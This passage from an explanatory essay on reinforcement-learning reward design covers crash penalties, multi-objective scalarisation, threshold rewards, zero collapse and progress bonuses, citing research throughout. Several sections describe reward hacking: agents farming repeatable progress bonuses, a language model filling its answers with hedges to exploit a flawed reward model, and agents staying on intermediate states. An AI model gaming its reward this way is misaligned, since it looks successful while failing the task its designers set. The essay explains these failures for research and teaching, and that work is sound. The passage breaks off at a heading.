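| Crash penalty | Return for crashing halfway | Distance per crash at which driving and parking are equal |
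|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | none: crashing halfway on every trip still beats parking |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 km |
| 15 | −10 | 1.5 km |
| 1,000 | −995 | 100 km |
| 1,000,000 | −999,995 | 100,000 km |

If a trip is worth 10 and a crash is penalised by 15, an agent prefers parking to crashing, but it still prefers driving to parking even if it crashes on every second trip. For it to prefer parking unless it can drive at least 100,000 km per crash, the penalty would have to be a million. The second city-driving reward gives 36,000 per kilometre, so its collision penalty would have to rise from 100 to about 3.6 billion to set the same standard.

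Only two of the nine published rewards ranked parking above crashing halfway through a trip. The junction reward scores driving and parking equally at one crash per 0.11 km, and the reward for driving among pedestrians does so at one per 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues compared these rates with those of American drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash more often per kilometre than any other age group, and multiplied the teenagers' risk by 37 to estimate the rate for those who are legally drunk. Under the stricter reward, driving scores as well as parking even if the car crashes about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. By these estimates, the drunk teenagers drive roughly 2,000 km per crash and sober ones about 75,000 km, so a target of 100,000 km is not especially ambitious.

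The comparison is somewhat biased against the two rewards. The trips driven under them are about 20 and 40 metres long and consist almost entirely of junctions and bends, which are more dangerous per kilometre than the average road. The human figures also count only crashes reported to the police. But these differences would have to account for a factor of 2,000 for the crash rate under even the stricter reward to match that of a drunk teenage driver.

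### Would a large penalty stop the car from moving?

A designer might object that a huge crash penalty teaches the agent to stay parked. Early in training the agent drives badly, so each attempt incurs a large penalty, and it may learn to stay still before it learns to drive. A smaller penalty lets it gather experience.

In the invented example, the objection is right about beginners. A car that crashes once every 5 km earns 50 between crashes, so any penalty above 50, including one of a million, makes parking the better choice. The reward correctly ranks parking above driving for this car, but it gives the agent no reason to practise.

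Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves. In the example, the penalty could be just under 50 while the car crashes every 5 km and just under 5,000 once it drives 500 km between crashes. The penalty must eventually reach its true value, so the smaller penalties are only a temporary aid to learning and the reward that defines the task does not change. They add that a permanently low penalty would not solve the designer's problem, because the penalty that discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the car currently drives.

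This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not train a car this way and leave such a demonstration to future work. Such training would also be difficult in practice because crashes are rare. A car that crashes once per 100,000 km has about a 1% chance of crashing in 1,000 km of simulated driving, so the crash term, which has the largest weight, would almost never appear in its experience.

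### Choosing the exchange rates

A flat penalty also treats all crashes alike. Abouelazm and colleagues object that it punishes a gentle bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some rewards instead base the penalty on damage to the car, which is easy to compute in a simulator but very hard on a real road. The reward for driving among pedestrians subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. The penalty is roughly 2,500 at walking pace (about 1.4 m/s) and 100,500 at 10 m/s.

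Designers can also choose the rates by expressing every term in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest for driving. The reward would be the expected change in net profit for everyone the trip affects, so the terms would add up without separate weights. Some prices already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so it would treat a one-in-a-million risk of death as a cost of $11.60. Other prices are harder to find. Breaking a traffic law may lead to a fine, hours in court or even prison, and late braking may frighten a passenger without costing them any money. The designer still needs exchange rates, but has to state them in a unit that other people can check.

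Even perfectly chosen weights can fail to express a preference. Knox and colleagues found this when they tried to write a reward term for progress towards the destination, starting with the fraction of the route completed. One taxi service might always drop its passengers exactly halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service, but both complete half the route on average, so the term gives them the same score whatever its weight.

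### Trade-offs that no weights select

Weighted sums can also rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose a hospital robot delivers meals to two wards, and its designer can choose from three policies. The robot can spend the whole shift on ward A and deliver 10 meals there, do the same for ward B, or go back and forth and deliver only 4 to each because it loses time on the way.

| Policy | Meals for ward A | Meals for ward B |
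|---|---|---|
| Ward A only | 10 | 0 |
| Ward B only | 0 | 10 |
| Both wards | 4 | 4 |

None of these is better than another in every respect. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) gives the standard definitions. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the results of all such policies form the Pareto front. All three delivery policies are on the front. Which one is best depends on what the hospital wants. If it wants patients in both wards to be fed, the best policy is the one that serves both.

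No weighted sum can make that choice. Let a and b be the weights on meals for ward A and ward B, neither negative and at least one positive. The three policies score

- ward A only: 10a
- ward B only: 10b
- both wards: 4a + 4b

The larger of a and b is at least their average, (a + b)/2. So the better of the single-ward policies scores at least 5(a + b), which is always more than 4(a + b). Raising b moves the robot from ward A to ward B, but no value of b makes it serve both. A designer tuning the weights by trial and error would see the robot neglect one ward and then, after a small change, the other.

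On a graph with one axis for each ward, policies with the same weighted score lie on a straight line. Maximising the score moves this line outwards until it touches the last available point. The result (4, 4) lies below the line joining (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the moving line always passes (4, 4) before reaching at least one of them. If the robot could deliver 6 meals to each ward, equal weights would select that policy, with a score of 12 against 10 for the others. At 5 meals each, the three policies would tie.

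### When an average is no comfort

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the hospital doesn't need the policy in the dent. The robot could toss a coin each morning and serve only ward A or only ward B that day. Each ward would then get 5 meals a day on average, more than the 4 it gets under the policy in the dent. Felten and colleagues note that, on average, random mixtures of policies dominate the policies in the dents of the front. If a mixture is acceptable, a designer can keep using weighted sums.

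Fixed weights fail because they can never rank some policies first, whichever positive weights are chosen. The score of a mixture of policies lies between the scores of the policies in it, so at least one of them scores as well as the mixture or better. If the mixture beats a third policy on every objective, it also has a higher weighted score, so at least one policy in the mixture outscores the third.

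Training with equal weights, however, gives the agent no reason to toss the coin, because serving ward A, serving ward B and tossing the coin all score 10. The designer has to train two policies and arrange the alternation between them separately.

More importantly, patients on ward B can't eat tomorrow's average today. Whether the reply works depends on whether the hospital cares about results over many days or about each day. Let g be a function that turns the two meal counts into a single measure of value. A designer can apply it to the average result, or apply it to each day's result and then take the average:

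value of the average = g(E[G])

average of the values = E[g(G)]

Here E means the average over many episodes, and G is the pair of totals from one episode. Suppose the hospital judges a day by the ward that got fewer meals, so g takes the smaller number. The coin's average result is (5, 5), which has a value of 5. But each day one ward gets nothing, so the average of the daily values is 0. Serving both wards gives 4 by either calculation, so it is worse than the coin when g is applied to the average result and better when g is applied to each day before averaging.

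When g is a weighted sum, the two measures always agree. A weighted sum therefore gives the same score to 5 meals for each ward every day as to 10 and 0 on alternate days, just as the progress term gave the two taxi services the same score.

Felten and colleagues recommend judging the average result for repeated decisions such as investments, and judging each episode where every result is critical, as in cancer detection. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. A commuter may accept an occasional bad day in exchange for a shorter average journey, but a patient weighing the chance of a cure against side effects cares about the single result they will get.

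Some poor compromises come from the way agents learn, not from the weighted sum itself. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) examines algorithms that add up the objectives before working out how to change the policy. If an action is better than expected for one objective and equally worse for another, the two signals cancel and the agent learns nothing. In the paper's experiments, adding the objectives early shrank the learning signal by 60 to 65%. The paper's method limits the update for each objective separately before applying the weights, and it found a wider and better range of trade-offs than earlier methods. It still aims for the best weighted sum, though, so it offers no way to aim for a policy like serving both wards.

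### Measuring the worst shortfall

Chebyshev scalarisation can select policies in a dent. The designer names an ideal result z, usually one that is too good to achieve, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it:

score = the largest of λᵢ × |fᵢ − zᵢ|

Here fᵢ is the policy's result on objective i, and λᵢ is the weight on that objective. In the hospital example, suppose the ideal is 10 meals for each ward and both weights are 1. Serving only one ward leaves the other ward 10 meals short, for a score of 10. Serving both leaves each ward 6 meals short, for a score of 6. Lower is better, so the robot serves both wards. It would also do so with other weights, as long as neither is more than 5/3 times the other.

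The designer still has to choose numbers, which now include the ideal. If the designer believes ward A could receive 20 meals and sets the ideal to (20, 10), then serving only ward A scores 10, serving both scores 16 and serving only ward B scores 20. The robot picks the lowest score, so it goes back to neglecting ward B, although neither the weights nor the available policies have changed.

The largest shortfall is also harder to learn from than a sum. With a sum, each meal adds a fixed amount, so the agent needs to estimate only the reward still to come. With the largest shortfall, the value of the next meal for ward A depends on how many meals each ward has already had. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the agent must therefore consider both its current situation and the rewards it has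 already received.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, used a smoothed version of the method to train agents that divide a city's resources among competing needs. They report that it handles dents in the front better than weighted sums do, but still has trouble when the front also has gaps. In one of their problems, an objective gave no reward until production passed 5 units. The agents often wasted resources by making too few units to get any reward.

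### Putting the objectives in order

Designers often find it easier to say which goal comes first, and how much of it is enough, than to choose weights. With thresholded lexicographic ordering, as defined in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024), they rank the objectives and set a threshold for each one except the last. Any result above its threshold counts as equal to the threshold. Designers then compare two policies on the most important objective first, and move to the next only if the two are tied.

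For the hospital, the rule might be "at least 4 meals for ward A, then as many as possible for ward B". Serving only ward B fails the first part. Serving only ward A and serving both wards tie on the first part, because 10 meals count the same as 4. Serving both is better on the second part, since ward B gets 4 meals instead of 0. The designer doesn't have to decide how many ward B meals one ward A meal is worth. In driving, a rule of this kind could require a certain distance per crash before travel time counted. A constraint similarly sets a limit instead of a weight.

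The rule compares complete policies, but many learning algorithms never do that. Q-learning, for example, estimates the future reward for each action in each situation and picks the action with the best estimate. If results are partly random, applying the ordering at each step can lead to a policy that the same ordering ranks below another.

Vamplew and colleagues demonstrate this with a small task called Space Traders. A ship carries cargo from its home planet to another and returns with the payment. It must take as little time as possible while keeping at least an 88% probability of completing the round trip. It has three options in each direction. The times are averages that include failed flights.

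| Option | Outward: success | Outward: time | Return: success | Return: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect route | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct route | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The best fixed plan is to fly out directly and return indirectly. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average, since only 90% of ships make the return flight.

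An agent that chooses step by step, by contrast, considers only the return flight once it has reached the other planet. Teleporting falls below the 88% threshold, while the direct and indirect routes both meet it, so the agent takes the direct route because it is faster. When the agent chooses its outbound route, it therefore expects a return flight with a 90% chance of success. Flying out directly would lower the total chance to 81% and teleporting would lower it to 76.5%, so only the indirect route meets the threshold.

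The agent therefore learns to fly out indirectly and return directly. This policy is Pareto-dominated because it takes 19.9 units of time, while another policy takes 14.5 and also succeeds 90% of the time.

The error comes from testing the return flight alone against a threshold meant for the whole trip. If the ship flies out directly, one trip in ten fails before the return flight begins, and the choice of return route must account for that. Remembering past rewards does not help, because a ship that arrives safely has earned no success reward yet, whichever way it came. Requiring every single trip to meet the threshold does not help either, because only the indirect route both ways can do that, and it takes 22 units of time.

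Weighted sums can't find the best fixed plan either, because it lies in a dent in the trade-off curve. If the ship teleports out on 65% of trips and takes the indirect route out on the other 35%, always returning indirectly, it succeeds 90.25% of the time and takes 13.2 units on average. That beats the best fixed plan on both counts, provided the traders care only about averages and don't mind such variation between trips.

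Thresholds also make small errors more harmful. With a single objective, an agent that confuses two actions with nearly equal estimates loses little. But Ding and colleagues point out that near a threshold, a slight error can determine whether an action qualifies. If the agent's estimate for the direct return flight falls from 90% to 87%, it rules that flight out and chooses a very different one. Random outcomes make such errors more common.

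Tercan and Prabhu found a failure that can occur without randomness. In their maze, the first objective is to reach a goal, which gives a fixed reward, and the second is to avoid bad tiles on the way. If the threshold equals that reward and the discount factor is below 1, only the step that enters the goal meets the threshold, since every earlier step has a lower discounted value. Everywhere else, the agent keeps trying to improve the first objective and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every step from which the goal is still reachable meets the same threshold, so the agent can put off reaching the goal forever.

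Their alternative adjusts the whole policy at once. It improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, allowing only changes that should not make more important objectives worse. They tested it on two mazes of the kinds where the Q-learning version fails. In the maze where the first objective was to avoid bad tiles, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes, compared with 4 of 10 in the maze where the first objective was to reach the goal.

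## What a threshold does to learning

A threshold flag has the same value however far the reading is past the limit, and is zero however close the reading comes without crossing it. This makes the flag easy to write and check, but it also affects which behaviour gets the most reward and whether the agent can learn at all.

### Differences that a flag erases

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) measures what an agent loses when a flag replaces a graded reward. The task is to draw a box around an object in a photograph. The policy picks two numbers for the position of the box's centre, one for its width and one for its height. Each has 50 options, which gives 6.25 million possible boxes. The graded reward is the overlap, which is the area the drawn box shares with the correct one divided by the total area the two cover. It is 0 if the boxes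 do not touch and 1 if they are identical.

The researchers trained one policy on the overlap itself, one on whether the overlap exceeded 0.5, and one on whether it exceeded 0.75. They then tested all three at both thresholds. The table shows the approximate share of images on which each policy's preferred box passed.

| Reward in training | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
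|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Flag at 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Overlap itself | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Each threshold produced a policy that did well up to that threshold and badly beyond it. Letting the policy draw more boxes per image during training did not help, because a box that barely passed the threshold still earned the same reward as a nearly perfect one.

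A formula in the paper explains the loss. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward is

E[r] = ∫₀¹ P(r > τ) dτ

where P(r > τ) is the chance that an attempt scores above the level τ. The graded reward adds up these chances over every level, while a flag at 0.5 counts only the chance at 0.5. A policy that draws more boxes with an overlap above 0.9, but no more above 0.5, raises the first total and leaves the second unchanged.

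The graded run used TailRL, the paper's own method, which gives extra weight to reward levels that the policy rarely reaches. The two flag runs used MaxRL, which is equivalent to TailRL when the only rewards are 0 and 1. The comparison is therefore fair within this family of methods. However, GRPO and RLOO, two common algorithms for training language models, performed much worse with the same graded reward. TailRL beat both with 1/64 as many attempts per image. A designer who replaces a flag with a graded reward but keeps a common algorithm may therefore gain less than the table suggests.

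Erasing differences can also reverse a ranking. Skalse and colleagues describe an agent that can move left, move right or stay still. The true reward is a bell-shaped function of the agent's position, and the proxy is a step function. To add numbers to their example, suppose the true reward at a distance x from the peak is e^(−x²), and the proxy is 1 up to a distance of 1 and 0 beyond it.

| Position | Distance from the peak | True reward | Step reward |
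|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |

The agent is at B. If it stays, it earns 0.37 in true reward and 1 in step reward. If it moves to A or C with equal probability, it earns on average 0.51 in true reward and 0.5 in step reward. Moving earns more true reward but less step reward, so the two rewards form a hackable pair. By a general theorem, almost any two rewards do when random policies are included.

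The step reward never ranks a worse position above a better one. It ties A with B and ranks both above C. But it misleads the agent when a possible gain has to be weighed against a possible loss, because the agent earns nothing extra for moving from B to A. Any action with an uncertain result is a gamble of this kind, so the step reward makes an agent that is already past the threshold too cautious about trying to do better.

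### The cheapest way past the limit

Doing a job well usually takes effort, and a threshold reward doesn't increase for work beyond the threshold. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 10 for removing at least 80% of the dirt from a floor, minus 0.1 for the energy it uses to remove each percentage point. Removing 80% gives a total of 2, while removing all of it gives 0, so the robot stops at 80%. If the energy penalty rises to 0.13 per point, removing 80% gives −0.4, and the robot does best by not starting.

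If a robot receives a bonus c for doing at least h units of work and a penalty of k for each unit, the best amount of work is exactly h when c is greater than kh, and zero when c is smaller. A designer who adjusts k by trial and error will therefore see the robot do either h units or nothing.

A penalty that starts at a limit can also draw behaviour towards that limit. Jin and colleagues penalised their delivery drone for flying faster than 0.8 m/s. In a real flight, the drone averaged 0.803 m/s with this penalty and 1.097 m/s without it. With the penalty, it still spent 30% of the flight above 0.9 m/s, down from 75% without it. The limit worked more like a target speed than a maximum. That suited the designers, who wanted the drone to stay close to the speeds it had trained for. If the load had become dangerous at 0.8 m/s, they would have needed to set the limit lower.

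### Zero collapse

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The best bid is therefore the lowest one that wins, and anything slightly lower earns nothing. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, show that an agent can learn to bid well, slip below the winning bid and never recover. They write the payoff from a single auction as

r(a) = 0 if a < h

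r(a) = v − a if a ≥ h

where a is the agent's bid, h is the rival's bid and v is the value of winning. The payoff is flat at zero, jumps to v − h at the threshold and then declines. Here the threshold comes from the rules of the auction, but a designer who attaches a bonus to a limit, and charges for effort, creates much the same shape.

In the simulation, each episode has five auctions against a rival that always bids 5. The agent pays for each win immediately but receives the value of its wins only at the end. The maximum reward is 25, or 5 per auction, which implies that each win is worth 10. The policy draws its bids from a bell curve that starts with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At first, the agent therefore wins its auctions and roughly breaks even. It can earn more by bidding less, until its bids fall below 5.

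Kumar and colleagues tried two kinds of learning algorithm, REINFORCE and actor-critic. REINFORCE changes the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. In an actor-critic method, a second network, the critic, estimates future reward, and the policy learns from those estimates. They ran each setting three times, with 500 rounds per run and 50 episodes per round.

| Algorithm | Learning rate | What happened |
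|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁷ | all three runs improved briefly, then collapsed |
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁶ | two collapsed early and one stayed at a low reward |
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁵ | no run reached a useful reward |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁹ | slow progress, with no collapse in 500 rounds |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁸ | all three improved substantially, then collapsed |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁷ | collapse came much earlier |

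The REINFORCE update shows why an agent stays down once it has fallen. The direction in which it changes the policy's parameters θ is

Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Gₜ

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and Gₜ is the return from that step on. If the agent loses every auction, each Gₜ is zero and the whole sum is zero. The agent learns nothing from these episodes, not even that it should bid differently.

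It can recover only by winning again by chance, and that chance shrinks quickly as the mean bid falls. If the standard deviation is still 0.5, a mean bid of 4 means that about 2.3% of bids win, or roughly 6 of the 250 bids in a round. With a mean bid of 3, about 0.003% win, or one bid every 126 rounds. A single large update can lower the policy's mean bid from 4 to 3.

Every run in the table started with winning bids, so starting that way is not enough. It does help the agent begin, because most runs with an ordinary random start stayed at zero throughout. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, makes a lost auction count against low bids as long as the agent still expects to win. In one version of the experiment, this greatly reduced the drops in reward. But the REINFORCE results in the table were the same with and without a baseline, because once the agent stops winning,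 a baseline does not indicate whether to bid higher or lower.

Two other changes worked better. One was to cap the size of each update by setting the learning rate to

α = √(ε / (‖g‖² + 10⁻¹²))

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, so that no update moves the parameters by more than √ε. A small fixed learning rate does not guarantee this, because a large gradient can still produce a large step. With the cap, every REINFORCE run kept a high reward for 1,000 rounds. The other change was to replace the network's output function, which is completely flat for negative inputs, with a smooth one. This also prevented collapse at some learning rates, though at others it made learning very slow.

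With both changes in place, the actor-critic method still collapsed in two of three runs at the middle setting of ε and in all three at the largest. Kumar and colleagues examined the critic in one run of the original version shortly before it collapsed. By their reference estimate, a bid just below 5 was worth about 10 in future reward and a bid just above 5 about 15. The critic valued them at about 0 and −5, reversing their order. Smaller updates cannot correct a wrong ranking. The drop of 5 between the critic's two values equals the price of the win, which suggests that the critic had learned the immediate cost but not the value that arrives at the end.

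Zero collapse is a failure to learn rather than a form of reward hacking, because the agent does badly even on the reward it trains on. The evidence comes from one simulated auction, very small networks and three runs per setting, so it shows that collapse can happen but not how common it is.

An agent can also stay too far from a sudden drop in reward. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a language model to make C++ programs run faster. The reward was 0 if the rewritten program gave wrong outputs and otherwise equalled its speed-up, so copying the original earned 1. At first, 74.4% of the model's attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were both correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy. More than 98% of its programs were correct, and its average reward was just under 1. With TailRL, the model kept trying risky rewrites and made more mistakes,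 but averaged 2.92. Copying had a lower average reward but was dependable, and the model settled on it under GRPO and RLOO before it had learned to write faster programs.

### Where the limit is

In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to work out a user's taste in films. The model asks the user to compare pairs of films, then describes the user's preferences as a list of numbers. A similarity score compares this list with the true one and equals 1 when the balance of preferences matches perfectly. The reward is 1 if the score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried four thresholds.

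| Threshold | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with PPO | 55.33 | 42.00 | 33.67 | 4.33 |
| Score with PPO and early cut-off | 63.00 | 49.00 | 37.67 | 3.67 |

The second row shows results with the paper's own improvement, which ends a training conversation early when the model's estimate gets worse twice in a row. This adds 7 or 8 points at the two lower thresholds and nothing at 0.95. Zou and colleagues explain that at very high thresholds the model receives a reward too rarely for PPO to learn from it, while at thresholds below 0.80 it receives one almost all the time, so the reward hardly distinguishes good estimates from poor ones. They chose 0.88 for their main experiments.

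Part of the drop probably has a simpler cause, which is a stricter test. The score is the percentage of final estimates above a threshold, and that threshold seems to move with the one used in training. If so, a policy that never changed would also score lower at 0.95 than at 0.85. Separating this effect from worse learning would require testing all four policies at the same thresholds, as Ramasubramanian and colleagues did with their boxes.

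There is still good reason to expect both extremes to hurt learning. Algorithms such as GRPO compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones. If every attempt earns the same reward, the comparison gives no learning signal. With eight independent attempts that each pass with probability p, the chance that all eight earn the same reward is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance that one attempt passes | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
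|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all eight earn the same | 92% | 43% | 0.8% | 43% | 92% |

A threshold that suits a beginner therefore becomes less useful as the agent improves, while one that suits an expert gives a beginner almost nothing to learn from. The same is true of pass-or-fail checks on a language model's answers. A designer can raise the threshold in stages, just as one could raise a crash penalty as a car's driving improves, but has to know how often the agent currently passes. No single threshold suits every task. In the box-drawing task, the stricter flag did as well as the looser one even on the easiest test, presumably because the policy met the stricter flag often enough to learn from it.

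### Noise near the limit

The patrol robot from the first section adds 1 to a room's score if the temperature is above 60 °C. Suppose its sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 °C.

| True temperature | 58 °C | 59 °C | 60 °C | 61 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the flag is on | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% |

A one-degree error hardly changes the score unless it flips the flag. Averaging ten readings would cut the standard deviation to about 0.32 °C and the chance of a false flag at 59 °C to below 0.1%. But in a room at exactly 60 °C, that chance would stay at 50% no matter how many readings the robot averaged.

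The problem gets worse if the designer rewards the robot for crossing the limit instead of for being past it. Suppose the designer wants the robot to find new hot spots and gives it a bonus of 1 each time the reading rises past 60 °C. A robot that enters a burning room at 90 °C and stays there gets the bonus once, but a robot that stands still where the temperature is exactly 60 °C gets it every time one reading is below the limit and the next is above it. If the errors in the readings are independent, this happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per step, or about 50 times in 200 steps.

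Using two limits removes most of this accidental reward. If the robot earns a bonus when the reading rises past 62 °C, and can't earn another until the reading has fallen below 58 °C, the robot at 60 °C collects about two bonuses in 200 steps. But a robot could still earn bonuses deliberately by stepping in and out of the burning room, collecting one every second step, or 100 in total.

### When a threshold removes noise

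A threshold can also remove noise, if it falls in the right place. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers, often give different scores to equally good answers. For a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, the reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not, got −18.8, higher than Farah. A language model trained on such scores can learn to give answers that score higher but are no better.

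Their theory assumes that true quality comes in whole levels u = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and that the reward model's score is

r = s × u + d + error

where s and d are constants and the error is always smaller than s/2 in either direction. The scores for each level then form a band, and the bands do not overlap. A better answer always scores higher than a worse one, but two equally good answers almost never score the same. If there are two levels and the designer puts a threshold midway between their bands, all good answers earn 1 and all bad ones earn 0. This removes the noise and keeps every real difference.

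If the threshold instead runs through the middle of a band, two equally good answers get different rewards half the time, and those rewards differ as much as the rewards for a good and a bad answer. This happens to the patrol robot in a room at 60 °C. No threshold works perfectly on the Wimbledon question, because Sock outscored Farah.

Viswanathan and colleagues therefore group answers whose scores are probably close together and reward each group by its rank. To estimate the error in the scores, they score each answer several times with small random parts of the reward model switched off and use the variation between the results. The designer still has to decide what counts as close, and the best value ranged from 0.08 to 10 depending on the reward model.

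On a set of questions with several equally good answers, Skywork V1's raw scores put the better answer clearly ahead in 99.2% of pairs and treated equally good answers as equal in 42.4%. Grouping changed these figures to 97.4% and 52.5%. A cut at the median score changed them to 67.6% and 60.4%, removing more noise but also much of the useful information.

To test whether grouping prevents reward hacking, the researchers built a reward model with a known flaw. In 80% of its training examples, the preferred answer followed the instructions better. In the other 20%, it was the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly". A language model trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. A model trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept its ability to follow instructions.

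The paper also tests grouping on language models trained with four published reward models, using mathematics and instruction-following tasks. Grouping helped by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and did no significant harm in the rest. Each setting had only three runs, which weakens the finding of no significant harm. In one comparison, the average on a mathematics test fell from 51.6 to 33.4 after a single run broke down, but the results varied too much for the drop to count as significant. The paper acknowledges that grouping may slow learning.

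These results are consistent with the box-drawing experiment. The overlap between two boxes is calculated exactly, so a binary reward with a threshold at 0.5 discards real differences in quality among overlaps above 0.5. A reward model's score is an estimate, and many of the small differences that a threshold discards are errors.

### Steps and dead zones

A reward with several steps keeps more information than a single flag. In *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams*, Wulff and Lasheen (2026) trained two agents to tune the Proton Synchrotron, a CERN accelerator that prepares beams for the Large Hadron Collider. The machine splits each bunch of protons into three, and the agents adjust radio-frequency phases and a voltage until the three bunches match. Each attempt starts from a fixed penalty, which shrinks in steps as the bunches become more alike. Reaching the target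 earns a reward of 100 and ends the episode.

Wulff and Lasheen report that this reward led to the best settings faster than comparable continuous rewards did, but they give no figures for the continuous versions. In 50 simulated tests, both agents always reached the target. The phase agent needed an average of 3.6 adjustments and the voltage agent 1.64.

The set-up avoids most of the problems that a single flag causes. The agent can tell from the shrinking penalties which direction is better. It is also unlikely to get stuck on a flat stretch, because it starts with phase errors of at most 10 degrees and can change each phase by up to 10 degrees at a time. The target is the beam quality the researchers wanted, so the agent doesn't need to go beyond it. The agent can collect the reward of 100 only once. The researchers still had to find the other thresholds and penalties by trial and error.

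A dead zone removes the jump altogether. Jin and colleagues penalised abrupt changes in their drone's commands by

penalty = weight × max(0, change − limit)

A penalty with a dead zone is zero for command changes up to a limit, then rises in a straight line. It let the drone learn its task over a much wider range of weights than a penalty on every change did. The rewards for approaching the hook's target add up to at most 0.6 per step. At a weight of 2.0, a penalty on every change outweighs them, and the drone learned to keep its commands almost constant instead of doing the task. With the dead zone, small changes are not penalized at any weight, so a drone that flies smoothly can collect the full reward.

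The choice of limit also mattered little for success in these simulated tests, although lower limits gave smoother control. Because the penalty starts from zero, errors in readings near the limit have only a small effect. The drone's speed penalty has the same form, with a weight of 0.3. A reading 0.05 m/s over the limit therefore incurs a penalty of 0.015, whereas a flag at the same limit would impose its full penalty.

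## Bonuses for progress that can be collected again and again

The patrol robot can keep earning its bonus by stepping in and out of a burning room because it loses nothing for crossing back. Rewards for progress often have the same flaw. Designers add them when the outcome comes too late or too rarely for an agent to learn from. They reward the agent for each step that usually leads to the goal, such as getting a metre closer or picking up a key. If the agent can repeat such a step, it may earn more by doing so than by finishing the task.

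### Fifty points without arriving

Suppose a robot on a grid starts ten steps from its goal, which lies above it and to the right. Each step towards the goal earns 1, each step away earns 0, and arriving earns another 10 and ends the episode. The direct route earns 20.

The robot can also move right, up, left and down. The first two steps bring it closer to the goal and earn 1 each. The other two take it back to where it began and carry no penalty. One lap therefore earns 2 in four steps. In an episode of 100 steps, the robot completes 25 laps and earns 50 without reaching the goal.

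A larger bonus for arriving only partly solves this. Once the bonus exceeds 40, the direct route earns more than circling for the whole episode, but in an episode of 1,000 steps the bonus would have to exceed 490. Even then, the robot earns more by delaying. With the original bonus of 10, it can make 22 laps and then walk to the goal, earning 64 points in 98 steps. Raising the bonus adds the same amount to this plan as to the direct route, so the direct route always earns 44 points less.

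Discounting changes the comparison because it shrinks the reward from later laps.

| Discount factor | Direct route | Circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 18.7 | 50.5 |

A designer who raises the discount factor to make the robot plan further ahead could therefore cause the circling.

A bonus for an intermediate step can trap an agent even when it is small compared with the reward for the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves this for an environment with three states. The agent waits in an ordinary state until it can move to a preparatory state, from which it can step to the goal. After reaching the goal, it returns to the ordinary state. If the wait lasts 100 steps on average, each step in the preparatory state gives a reward of −1, and the goal gives 100, an agent that always heads for the goal earns about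 0.97 per step.

Now suppose the designer gives the preparatory state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. On this proxy, an agent that keeps heading for the goal earns about 1.03 per step, while one that stays in the preparatory state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward falls to −1 per step, the lowest possible. Such a small bonus has this effect because the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can remain in the preparatory state indefinitely.

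The same can happen when no designer has written a bonus. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward function fitted to human judgements. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, presumably because the people judging could see that success was near, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

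### The bicycle and the boat

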